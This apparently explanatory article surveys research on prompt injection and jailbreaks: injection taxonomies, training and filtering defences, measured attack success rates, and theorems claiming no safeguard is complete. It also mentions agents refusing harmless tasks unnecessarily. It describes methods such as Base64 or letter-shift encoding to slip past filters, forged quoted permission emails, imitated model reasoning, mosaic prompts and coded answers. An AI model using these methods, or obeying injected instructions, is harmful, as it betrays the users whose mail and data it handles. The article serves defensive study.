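If the taxonomy is roughly complete, a tester has to cover 34 techniques and a list of places where text can enter, rather than 10^1,000,000 inputs. Damianakis and Psounis have some evidence that it is. They reviewed 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classification schemes. About half of the categories described how attackers build injections, and all of those fitted into the six classes. The rest described other things, such as the attacker's goal.

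But the classes are so broad that nearly any new text would fit one of them, so the absence of a seventh class is weaker evidence than it seems that the list is complete. Choi and colleagues demonstrated an attack that fits awkwardly, agent data injection, in which a forged list entry makes an agent press the wrong button. Structural spoofing covers the forgery, but PIAtlas assumes that every injection gives the model an instruction, and this one doesn't. New techniques and sub-techniques are a bigger problem than new classes. Damianakis and Psounis expect the list to grow, and Gavish describes how Google keeps discovering and cataloguing new attacks on its own products. A test that covers the whole list on the day a model is released can therefore miss a technique published the following week.

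Combining techniques also greatly increases the number of kinds of attack a test must cover. AutoPI uses one sub-technique per injection, whereas the median benchmark attack combines three techniques. Three of the 34 techniques can be chosen in 5,984 ways. AutoPI uses about 0.6 seconds of GPU time per attempt, so trying each combination once would take about an hour for one scenario. Three of the 132 sub-techniques can be chosen in 374,660 ways, which would take about 62 hours. A large company could do this, and it is far less work than trying every input. But one try per combination isn't enough if variants of a failed attack often succeed.

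For now the taxonomy is more useful for finding gaps in a test than for declaring a model secure. A developer can use it to notice that nobody has tried scenario framing on the email assistant. But even if ten attempts at scenario framing fail, an eleventh could still work. Damianakis and Psounis recommend that researchers publish results for each class separately. With such results for enough models, anyone could check whether a model's results on five classes predict its results on the sixth.

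## Whether training and filters stop attacks they have not seen

Schulhoff's claim that "you can't patch a brain" is about attacks that nobody has tried yet. A developer can usually stop a known attack, if only by training the model on its exact wording. An attack the developer hadn't seen is a harder test of the repair.

### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers train a model to obey an instruction hierarchy, which is a ranking of sources like the one in OpenAI's *Model Spec*. The model practises on conflicts between messages of different rank, and training makes it more likely to follow the higher-ranked message. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that ordinary code can grade. In one, the system message contains a secret PIN and forbids the model to reveal it. An attacker edits a lower-ranked message, and the code checks whether the reply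 contains the PIN.

Attackers that learn have beaten instruction-hierarchy training. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) reports that RL-Hammer reached an attack success rate of 72% against GPT-5, which had this training. GPT-5.1 had it too, but resisted only 5.2% of direct injections that imitated its own reasoning.

StruQ and SecAlign teach models the simpler rule that text in the data has no authority. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains how SecAlign's successor, Meta-SecAlign, makes its training examples.

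1. Take an exercise that contains a request and some data, such as an article to summarise.
2. Copy the request from another exercise into the beginning or end of the data.
3. Record the original model's reply to the untouched exercise as the good reply.
4. Record its reply to the copied request as the bad reply.
5. Train the model to prefer the good reply when it reads the data with the copied request in it.

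When Chen and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.6-27B this way, the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks fell from 26.9% to 2.2%. They then ran the genetic algorithm of Nasr and colleagues on 80 scenarios, with up to 800 tries each. It succeeded in 81.3% of the scenarios against the original model and 78.8% against the retrained one. The difference is two scenarios, which supports Schulhoff's claim about Meta-SecAlign.

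### Harder examples and a better target

Chen and colleagues blame two things for this failure. The copied requests are much easier to resist than a real attack, and the training formula, called DPO, holds the model back. DPO minimises

loss = −log σ( β log [π(g | x′) / π₀(g | x′)] − β log [π(b | x′) / π₀(b | x′)] )

Here g is the good reply, b is the bad reply and x′ is the input with the injection. π is the probability that the model being trained gives a reply, and π₀ is the same probability for the original model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model must stay to the original.

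DPO therefore compares the model with the original model's behaviour on injected text, which is the behaviour the developer wants to remove. The researchers' formula, SecPO, differs only in computing both π₀ terms on x, the same input without the injection.

Suppose that the original model is 1,000 times as likely to give the bad reply as the good one when it reads the injection, and that training has so far made the two equally likely. DPO counts this as a large improvement, so it pushes the model less to change further. SecPO compares the model with how the original behaves without the injection, when it might be 1,000 times as likely to give the good reply, so equal odds count as a large shortfall. With β at 0.1, the value the researchers used, SecPO pushes the model twice as hard as DPO.

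They also trained on stronger attacks. For each example, an attacker language model wrote eight injections in each round, a judge scored how far the model in training had followed them, and the attacker revised the best one. After 30 rounds, or 240 injections, the model trained on the most successful one. They did this with Llama 3.1 8B and then reused the recorded injections to train Qwen3.6-27B. The table gives the share of cases in which an attack on Qwen succeeded. PISmith is an attacker that Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) train by reinforcement learning, using only the target's replies.

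| Test | Original | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, genetic algorithm, 800 tries | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Simple text tasks, PISmith, 10 tries | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| Instructions in images to leak private data, 1,600 tries | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |

This is the best public evidence that a fix can also work against new attacks. The training included no agent tasks or images, and the injections came from a search against a different, smaller model. Training on stronger attacks and using SecPO both helped. On the simple text tasks, the genetic algorithm succeeded in 93.7% of cases against Meta-SecAlign, 60.9% after training on stronger attacks with DPO, and 13.3% with SecPO as well.

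Some of the test attacks resembled those used in training, though. The genetic algorithm, like the training attack, has a language model revise injections in response to scores, and Google's Gemini models wrote the injections for training and the AgentDojo test. PISmith works differently, so its 1.8% result is stronger evidence, but it had only ten tries per case. The researchers also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning and assumed that the application always correctly labels which text is untrusted.

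### Training an attacker and a defender together

A fixed set of attacks becomes easier for a model to resist as it learns. OpenAI addresses this with GPT-Red, an attacking model that keeps training while its targets improve. Wallace and colleagues describe each round of this self-play training.

1. A program picks an agent task, a defending model, an attacker's goal (such as deleting a directory) and a place where outside text reaches the agent.
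2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises it. It then submits a final version.
3. Automated checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The program inserts the final attack and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if it reaches its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the user's task.
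5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses made its attacks more varied. The final run used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI's post *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the attacker, also called GPT-Red, then broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from an indirect-injection competition, compared with 13% for the human participants.

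OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, then tested it on kinds of attacks kept out of training. For one set of attacks, the model trained on the weaker half and was tested on the stronger half. OpenAI also held back one dataset from each field, such as web search, and left coding agents out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. When GPT-Red made new attacks on it in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded.

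The clearest improvement was against attacks that imitate a model's reasoning, which Ye and colleagues discovered independently. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of these attacks, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. In published examples, its reasoning often identifies the text as a malicious injection, and in one it also describes tool output as untrusted. Ye and colleagues had concluded that models resist mainly by recognising familiar attacks. These examples fit that explanation, though there is some sign that the model also uses the text's source.

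OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of direct injections, but this rate mainly measures its resistance to GPT-Red, whose attacks it had trained on. The results on fields and datasets held out of training are a better guide to new attacks, and in some of those tests the model failed on almost half of the attacks. However, those attacks were unusually strong, and some of the apparent failures were scoring errors. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red didn't consider.

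### CoER and the choice of attacker

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, using three stages of training. Its attacker can inject text several times during one task and change its approach after seeing how the agent reacted.

First, the attacker learns from successful attacks written by stronger models. Then the attacker and defender train against each other and against saved earlier versions, so that the defender can still resist old attacks. The defender scores 1 for finishing the task safely, −0.2 for staying safe without finishing, and −1 if the attack succeeds. In the last stage, the saved attackers target two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The defender learns to imitate 5,760 runs, in most of which a stronger model resisted the attack and finished its task.

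On 1,187 test cases, the attack success rate fell from 41.3% to 25.8% after the two models had trained together, and to 0.2% after the imitation stage. The share of cases that the agent completed safely rose from 39.6% to 76.2%. Imitation was less effective without the earlier training. When a model skipped that training and learned from the same kind of runs, attacks succeeded in 6.0% of cases.

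The 0.2% depends heavily on the attacker. The attacker in this test succeeded in only 0.8% of cases against GPT-5.4, which had not been through CoER. When four saved attackers each made two attempts, at least one of the eight attempts succeeded in 5.0% of cases. On AgentLAB, an outside test in which GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks, the success rate was 37.4% for the original model, 15.8% after the joint training and 14.1% after imitation. Imitation had almost eliminated successes by the team's own attacker, but it made little difference against the attacks GPT-5.4 wrote.

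Zhang and colleagues trained new attackers against the finished model, and these succeeded at most 0.6% of the time. But the new attackers started from the old ones and shared the defender's base model. The researchers acknowledge that a different kind of attacker might find weaknesses theirs missed.

### More attacks can make a weaker defence

In November 2026, researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH reported an experiment in which a model trained on a larger number of successful attacks was less secure than one trained on fewer. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes the study, which introduced a system called PIPETTE.

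The team ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had seen. The highest hijacking rate across the three methods was 47.5% of tasks for the copy trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

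Those percentages are 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The team chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. But the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups tested, which makes the result more credible.

The proposed explanation is that once an attacking model finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it keeps repeating that trick. Both tools reward variety but measure it by differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of such rewordings may learn to resist only a few tricks and remain vulnerable to the rest.

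Damianakis and Psounis cite a study with a similar result. When a model's training also included computer-generated attacks that clustered around two templates, the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also note that Google trains Gemini on many kinds of attacks because a model trained on handwritten ones may not resist others.

PIPETTE sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for using a new one. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. After this training, standard injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models. Attackers who revised their text over around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks on the three models tested this way. Because PIPETTE changes both the attacks and the way the agent learns, these results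 don't show how much of the gain came from the variety of attacks.

Training a model to resist injections in one place can make it more vulnerable in another. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 describes early versions of the model that had learned to recognise injections in tool results but became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes into a message. One plausible reason is that the model had learned to distrust text because of where it appeared, not what it contained. If so, a user of the email assistant would lose the protection by pasting a stranger's email into the chat. Anthropic found this before release, but only because it tested pasted text as well as tool results.

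### Marking the text that came from outside

A developer can also change how the application presents untrusted text. In spotlighting, the developer marks all text from outside sources and instructs the model not to obey anything marked. The marks can surround the text or appear throughout it. Placing them throughout makes it harder for an attacker to fake the end of the untrusted part.

Spotlighting uses ordinary code to mark untrusted text. The code can guarantee that the marks are in the right place, but not what the model does with them. Spotlighting stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but hardly any adaptive ones, and in tests by He and colleagues it removed only 7 of 96 distinct vulnerabilities.

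Marks are more useful when the model is trained with them, as in StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and SecPO. An attacker can't insert the real marks but can imitate them, so training on many imitations helps the model learn to follow the real ones. Marks don't help if the application labels a stranger's text as the user's.

### What a filter catches and what it misses

A filter against prompt injection can catch familiar phrases and many rewordings that a list of forbidden phrases would miss. Adding a filter doesn't require retraining the agent's model, so a company can use one with a model it didn't build.

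The filter has to read everything the agent reads, so developers usually make it much smaller than the agent's model to save time and money. An attacker can exploit this by sending an email with a Base64-encoded instruction to forward the mail, which a small filter may be unable to decode but the larger model can. The developer could have the filter block every string it can't read, but that could also block ordinary emails containing tracking codes, attachments or foreign languages. The developer could also decode Base64 before filtering, but the attacker could then use another code. A filter as capable as the agent costs much more to run, and if it is also a language model, an injection may work on it too.

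Attackers can get past filters without encoding their text. Nasr and colleagues got past four filters, often with ordinary-looking text. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* reports that its trained attacker also evaded several detectors.

Schulhoff concludes that filters do not work, because attackers of live systems keep trying until something gets through. The case for filters is that they don't have to stop every attack by themselves. If a model follows 10% of injections and a filter misses 10%, only 1% succeed, provided the two fail independently.

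Anthropic's browser tests give this argument some support. According to figures reproduced in *Prompt Injection Robustness*, attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 80.4% of the time without added safeguards and 7.4% with them. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell from 55.4% to 4.1%. In both cases, the safeguards cut successful attacks by about nine-tenths. A better model helped even more. Only 1 of 148 attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview without added safeguards, and none succeeded with them. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying the success rate is about zero when Claude Opus 5 runs with injection detectors and Auto Mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding tool.

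The weak point in the calculation is its assumption that the filter and the model fail independently. An injection disguised as a routine step can get past a filter and persuade the model for the same reason, and an attacker who can practise on the whole system will look for text that does both. A stranger who sends one email to someone else's assistant usually can't practise like that. The malicious injections that Google found on the public web were also crude, and a filter should catch many of those. Schulhoff's conclusion is therefore sound for a patient attacker who can see the result of each try, but too sweeping for other attackers. It is a good reason not to give an agent more permissions just because the agent has a filter.

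### The cost of false alarms

Injections are rare in ordinary text, so even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms. At a rate of one injection per 100,000 web addresses, an agent that read 100,000 pages would meet about one real attack. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. A rate of 0.05%, which Anthropic's best jailbreak filters achieved on ordinary traffic, would still produce about 50. People who have to approve every flagged page will soon do so without looking.

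When a detector discards an email, as Zorz describes PromptGuard doing, the user also loses any information they needed from it. An attacker could exploit this by adding a suspicious phrase to a message to keep the agent from reading it.

Training can produce the same fault, because a model that stops work whenever data looks odd is hard to hijack. CoER therefore penalises a defender that stays safe but doesn't finish its task. Chen and colleagues tested models on AgentDyn, in which agents must change their plans in response to what they read. Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the harmless tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%, a gap of eight tasks out of 60. They attribute much of Opus 5's lower score to unnecessary refusals. Their own model completed 71.7% both before and after training, so better resistance doesn't have to make an agent less useful.

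### Which repairs carry over, and against whom

Chen and colleagues examined 147 of the attacks that still worked on their model and found that they often presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one, the user asked the agent to repair a programming environment. According to a file in the project, the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran a program with weak encryption. The agent repaired the environment and also wrote and ran the program.

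More training of the same kind may not fix this, because the examples teach the model to ignore every instruction in the data. Real users often want an agent to follow some of those instructions, such as the installation steps in a project's documentation, so the model has to judge which ones the user would have authorised. Chen and colleagues list this as an open problem and don't think prompt injection is solved.

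Their training raised the average cost of a successful attack on AgentDojo from $5.92 to $34.90. That increase would matter to a criminal who sends injections to thousands of strangers, but it is very little to someone who wants access to one executive's mailbox. Recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused to help the team write injections, but attackers can use open models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, which did not refuse.

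Schulhoff is nearly certain that a model is still vulnerable after a fix. That holds for the model as a whole, since none of these repairs stopped every attack, but some kinds of attack now work much less often. Imitated reasoning used to succeed almost every time and now rarely does. Training on strong, varied injections has also helped against injections with new wordings, in new tasks and even in pictures. It has helped least against attackers whose methods differ from those used in training and against requests that look like part of the agent's job. A developer who retrains a model this way can expect to stop most strangers who get only a few tries, but not a well-funded attacker who can practise on the same model.

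## Proofs that no fixed set of safeguards is complete

Experiments can show that a particular defence fails, but not that every future defence will. Several researchers have tried to prove the general claim. Their theorems rest on very different assumptions, and the best-known one proves much less than NIST announced.

### A proof based on Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that for any finite set of mathematical rules, some true statements can't be proved from those rules. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends this result to AI safeguards. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, published the paper in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

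Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of the theorem, which concerns the shortest program that outputs a given text. A short program can output a million copies of the letter A, but a million random letters usually need a program about as long as the letters themselves.

1. Choose a number n, such as a million, and take the statement "no program of n bits or fewer outputs the text x".
2. Only finitely many programs are that short, and each outputs at most one text. The statement is therefore true of all but finitely many texts.
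3. Suppose that a proof checker, a program that tests whether a proof is valid, can confirm the statement for at least one text. An engineer could then write a search program that tries every text with every possible proof and outputs the first text for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. The search program has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits (20 for a million), and a fixed amount of other code. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
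5. The search program would then output a text that, according to an accepted proof, no program that short can output. This is impossible, so the checker can't confirm the statement for any text, even though it is true of nearly all of them.

Vassilev applies these steps to the prompts that a safety policy forbids and treats the safeguards as the checker. He concludes that, whatever the policy, some prompts will get past it. In NIST's June 2026 announcement of the proof, he says there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

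### Why the conclusion doesn't follow

The unprovable statement is about the length of a program, and a filter can detect a harmful prompt without determining that length. Suppose a policy forbids every text that begins with the letter A. One line of code can enforce this policy without error, so nobody can get past it. Vassilev's argument still applies to the policy, because infinitely many texts begin with A and no checker can confirm that any of them needs a very long program.

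Vassilev also defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy classifies as unacceptable and blocks. Taken literally, this definition means the policy already blocks every prompt in the proof.

The theorem also doesn't require the system to be useful, so it applies even to a system that refuses every request and therefore can't be jailbroken. A convincing proof would have to show that no system can block every harmful request and still answer harmless ones.

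Step 2 requires an infinite set of forbidden prompts. Vassilev argues that if the set were finite, adding a harmless remark about the weather to its longest prompt would make a longer one that is still forbidden. The argument is valid, but the prompts it produces are all variants of one attack, and a single defence might stop them all. The erase-and-check method does so for every suffix of up to 20 tokens.

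Real models have a finite context window, so Vassilev proves a separate theorem for them. In one of the two cases he considers, programs of n bits or fewer can output every forbidden prompt that fits in the window, so the statement in step 1 is false for all of those prompts. Vassilev writes that the theorem still holds because the checker can't prove the statement. But no sound checker can prove a false statement, and the theorem was supposed to supply a true one that the checker can't prove.

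This case could easily arise in practice. A window of a million tokens holds about four million characters, or 32 million bits, and a program that prints its contents needs only slightly more. The search program has to include the checker, so if the checker is a filter with a billion 16-bit parameters, n has to be larger than 16 billion. The statement is then false for every prompt that fits in the window. The finite proof can work only if the checker is much smaller than the window.

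Vassilev's practical advice is better than the proof. He recommends that companies employ people to look continually for new attacks, update the safeguards whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly from successful attacks. The goal is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can spend. He also points out that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works. Experiments support his advice independently of the proof. Chen and colleagues' training, for example, made a successful attack about six times as expensive. The advice to update the safeguards is the least certain part, because a model can learn to resist the known attacks and little else.

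### Programs that no filter can judge

In *Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) consider what a text means or does, which is closer to what a safety filter has to judge. They posted an earlier version, *LLM Censorship*, in July 2023.

The proofs start from Rice's theorem, from 1953. It rules out any method that can always tell from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. To see why, suppose a filter could always tell whether a program would delete the user's files. Someone could then take any program that deletes nothing and add a final line that deletes everything. The new program would delete the files only if the original part finished, so the filter could be used to find out whether the original program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in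 1936 that no general method can do this.

No filter can therefore correctly judge every program that a code-writing chatbot could produce. A filter can still be safe if it blocks every program it can't verify, but it will then block some harmless ones. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory. They also acknowledge that attackers may not be able to find the undecidable cases reliably, so requiring a filter to handle all of them may be too strict.

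### Coded answers and harmless parts

Their second theorem applies to answers of limited length. Suppose a filter allows a cake recipe and forbids instructions for a weapon. A user and a model could share a code in which the cake recipe stands for the weapon instructions. A filter that sees only the recipe can't detect whether the user has such a code. If it has to block every answer that could carry forbidden content, it must block everything.

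The theorem assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes. Glukhov and colleagues note that, in practice, attackers don't know in advance which answers the filter allows, so they would use a general cipher. Most ciphers produce text that looks like gibberish, which a filter can block. Even so, the researchers got GPT-4 Turbo to exchange encrypted messages and return unsafe answers that other models didn't recognise as harmful.

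The theorem also doesn't cover a filter that reads the question along with the answer. Anthropic adopted this kind of filter after attackers got coded answers past its older one.

If questions are not filtered, a user can extract any forbidden text from a model that may say only "yes" or "no" by asking for one bit of it in each conversation. A text of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 8,000 conversations.

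Glukhov and colleagues' third result concerns what they call a mosaic prompt, in which a user asks for the parts of something harmful in separate conversations and then assembles them. Ransomware, for instance, consists of functions that can each have an innocent use, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time has no basis for blocking requests for any of them. A company could look for patterns across a user's conversations, but the user can open several accounts or go to several companies.

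Mosaic prompts are a practical attack, but they work only for someone who knows how to fit the permitted answers together. In the extreme case, a user could get every letter of a forbidden text from permitted answers, but would have to know the text already to put the letters in order. Mosaic prompts are therefore most useful to people who have some expertise and want to save time.

### Prompts that take too long to check

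Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that a filter can fail completely if it has much less computing power than the model it protects. Unlike Vassilev's theorem, theirs requires the filter to let ordinary prompts through with high probability.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which take a long time to solve but only a moment to create. One such puzzle starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time:

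f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

For example, with n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can instead divide 2^10 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, take the remainder, 4, and calculate 2^4, which is also 16. If n is the product of two enormous primes, cryptographers assume that only someone who knows the primes can find the answer much faster than by squaring t times. Using more computers doesn't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

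The attack has four steps.

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and uses its solution as the key to encrypt a harmful request.
2. The attacker has a language model write an ordinary-looking prompt, but replaces the random numbers it uses to choose tokens with the puzzle and the encrypted request.
3. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't tell these numbers from random ones. It therefore can't tell the prompt from an ordinary prompt.
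4. The target model works out which numbers produced the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

Step 4 is the weak point because Ball and colleagues have to invent a model that behaves this way. The theorem proves that such a model could exist, but it doesn't show that Claude or GPT is one. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), they admit that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but argue that a filter imposed from outside, for instance by a regulator, should work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. That is a good argument against a universal guarantee, but it matters much less to a company protecting its own model.

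The theorem also covers only filters that can't see inside the model, so it doesn't apply to the probe in Anthropic's latest jailbreak defence.

A related theorem covers filters on answers, even filters more powerful than the model. It assumes that no one can quickly compute the harm in an answer. This could be true of a business plan whose bad effects take years to appear, but it isn't true of a tool call that sends the user's mail to a stranger's address.

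Ball and colleagues also tested two small filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them in plain text and 88% after the researchers shifted each letter three places along the alphabet. For ShieldGemma, the figure rose from 79% to 92%. Like the Base64 attacks, the experiment shows that a model can often read text its filter can't. It doesn't confirm the theorem, because a few lines of ordinary code can undo this cipher.

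### Rewriting prompts instead of blocking them

A defence can also rewrite a dangerous prompt into a safe one before the model reads it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that such a defence can't have all three of these properties:

- continuity, which means that similar prompts get similar rewrites,
- usefulness, which means that safe prompts stay exactly as they are, and
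- completeness, which means that every prompt is safe after rewriting.

A one-dimensional example shows the basic idea. Suppose each prompt has a danger score from 0 to 1 and is safe if the score is below 0.5. The defence leaves safe prompts unchanged, including those at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. If similar prompts get similar rewrites, it must also leave a prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt isn't safe.

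This basic result yields only a borderline prompt. Bhatt and colleagues show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through if danger rises faster near the boundary than the rewriting can reduce it.

Bhatt and colleagues verified about 360 theorems with the proof checker Lean, so the mathematics is sound, but its assumptions don't fit text. Text is made of separate tokens, so it isn't continuous, and adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request. They also prove a much weaker version for finite sets of prompts, which shows that a complete defence must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. This loses little if the defence replaces many hostile emails with the same warning.

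The theorem doesn't cover most defences companies use. Bhatt and colleagues list safety training, blocklists, filters that reject prompts, filters on answers, and human review among the exceptions.

### Why a rare behaviour can come back

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study the model itself. They describe the probability P that a model gives to a text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

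P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before the model has read anything. Safety training makes α very small. But a prompt changes the weights, because text that the bad part would be much more likely to write is evidence that the bad part is writing. On average, each sentence of such text multiplies the odds in favour of the bad part by at least e^β, where β measures how different the two parts are. The number of sentences that is enough to bring out the bad behaviour is

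(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

where ε is how far the model's behaviour may still differ from that of the bad part. For models in the Llama 2 family, Wolf and colleagues estimated that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With values of 20 and 5, the bad part starts with a weight of about one in 485 million. Yet with an ε of 0.01, a little over five sentences are enough. Training that made α another thousand times smaller would cost the attacker only about 1.4 more sentences.

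This theorem is more informative about real attacks than the others so far because it includes a method of attack, which is to write text in the style of the bad part. Wolf and colleagues couldn't separate the parts of a real model, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and fed its text to the original. After about three sentences, the original began to behave badly too. Starting with an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

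These tests covered a lack of agreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are presumably easier to bring out than dangerous technical knowledge. The theorem also assumes that the bad part stays bad whatever the prompt, and that every further sentence helps to tell the two parts apart. Nobody has shown that current models meet these conditions. A separate filter would also have a good chance of detecting the attack, since the prompt consists of the behaviour the developer wants to prevent.

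### When a lie looks the same as the truth

The theorem that best fits the email assistant requires no assumptions about how language models work. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) bases it on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether it is proper to share information depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a patient's test results may go to a doctor but not to an employer.

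Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five questions to an agent's actions. For any of these questions, an attacker can supply a false answer that would make the action proper if it were true. Suppose the user has asked the agent to forward mail about operations to a colleague, and an email arrives saying the colleague has a new address. The agent should use the new address if the email is true, but not if an attacker wrote it.

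Suppose that the assistant has no way to tell these situations apart, and let p be the probability that it forwards the mail. If the email is false, the attack succeeds with probability p. If it is true, the assistant wrongly refuses with probability 1 − p. The two error rates always add up to 1:

p + (1 − p) = 1

An assistant that falls for only 5% of such attacks must therefore refuse 95% of the genuine requests that look identical to them. Better training can't change this, and a human assistant with the same information would face the same trade-off.

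The proof is correct, but it applies only when the two situations look the same to the assistant. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they haven't proved that such a pair exists in every system. The assistant might be able to tell the situations apart by checking a company directory for the colleague's new address or by asking the user. They expect the ambiguity to become more common as agents work with less supervision, which is plausible but isn't part of the theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover how serious each of the two errors is. If genuine changes of address are rare and a question to the user takes ten seconds, an assistant that always asks loses very little.

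Their experiments show that such claims easily mislead current agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails meant to make an assistant running on the same model send a reply the user hadn't authorised. With up to 45 tries per scenario, the attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrefined emails. Its first email worked 61.4% of the time. Without changes, the best emails also worked in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

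The most common trick was to quote a forged earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission. These attacks succeeded because nothing checked the user's sent mail, which could have exposed the forgery. The test also favoured the attacker by telling the assistant to send mail whenever this seemed appropriate, without asking the user.

In another of their tests, which had no attacker, a colleague's email asked for one thing the user had authorised, such as updating a tracker, and one the user had not, such as confirming a deal with an outside company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly wrote to the outsider in 6% of scenarios, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the user added that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Many of the errors that looked like bad judgement therefore came from a gap in the instructions.

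### Whether an attack exists and what it costs to find

A proof that some prompt will defeat a safeguard does not show how long an attacker would need to find that prompt, which could be a minute or centuries. A successful attack on ordinary encryption also always exists, because one of the possible keys is the right one. This is not considered a flaw, because a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values and an attacker who can only guess has no realistic chance of finding the right one.

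If each try costs c and succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, an attacker can expect to spend

c / q

before the first success. At one cent per try, an attack that works once in a hundred tries costs a dollar, and one that works once in a trillion tries costs ten billion dollars. Neither Vassilev's theorem nor Rice's gives any information about q. Ball and colleagues' attack is cheap to prepare, but only against a model built to fall for it. Wolf and colleagues and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe attacks that are cheap against models people have actually used, and in both cases the evidence for this is an experiment and not the theorem.

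The encryption example is reassuring partly because cryptographers have spent decades looking for shortcuts to the standard ciphers, and they choose key lengths by estimating how much work the best known shortcut would take. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for a language model. Searches such as GCG are shortcuts too, and better attackers keep lowering the price. A model that nobody could jailbreak for less than $14,000 in one test may cost far less to break when the next generation of attacking models arrives.

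The cost per attacker also depends on how many people can use the attack. If a thousand people share a universal jailbreak that cost $14,000 to find, each can use it for $14 until the company blocks it. An injection that depends on the details of one executive's mailbox can't be shared this way, but the contents of that mailbox may be worth more than $14,000 to the attacker. Vassilev's goal of pricing attackers out is therefore easier to reach against some attackers than others. A company can find out how close it is to that goal only by paying people to attack its system.

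## Designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do

When security engineers have to use a component they can't trust, they usually assume it will fail and put ordinary code around it to limit the damage. In an agent, that code would check each tool call before the application carries it out. A rule against sending mail to strangers, for example, applies whatever the model has read, so the developer doesn't have to predict how an attacker will word an injection.

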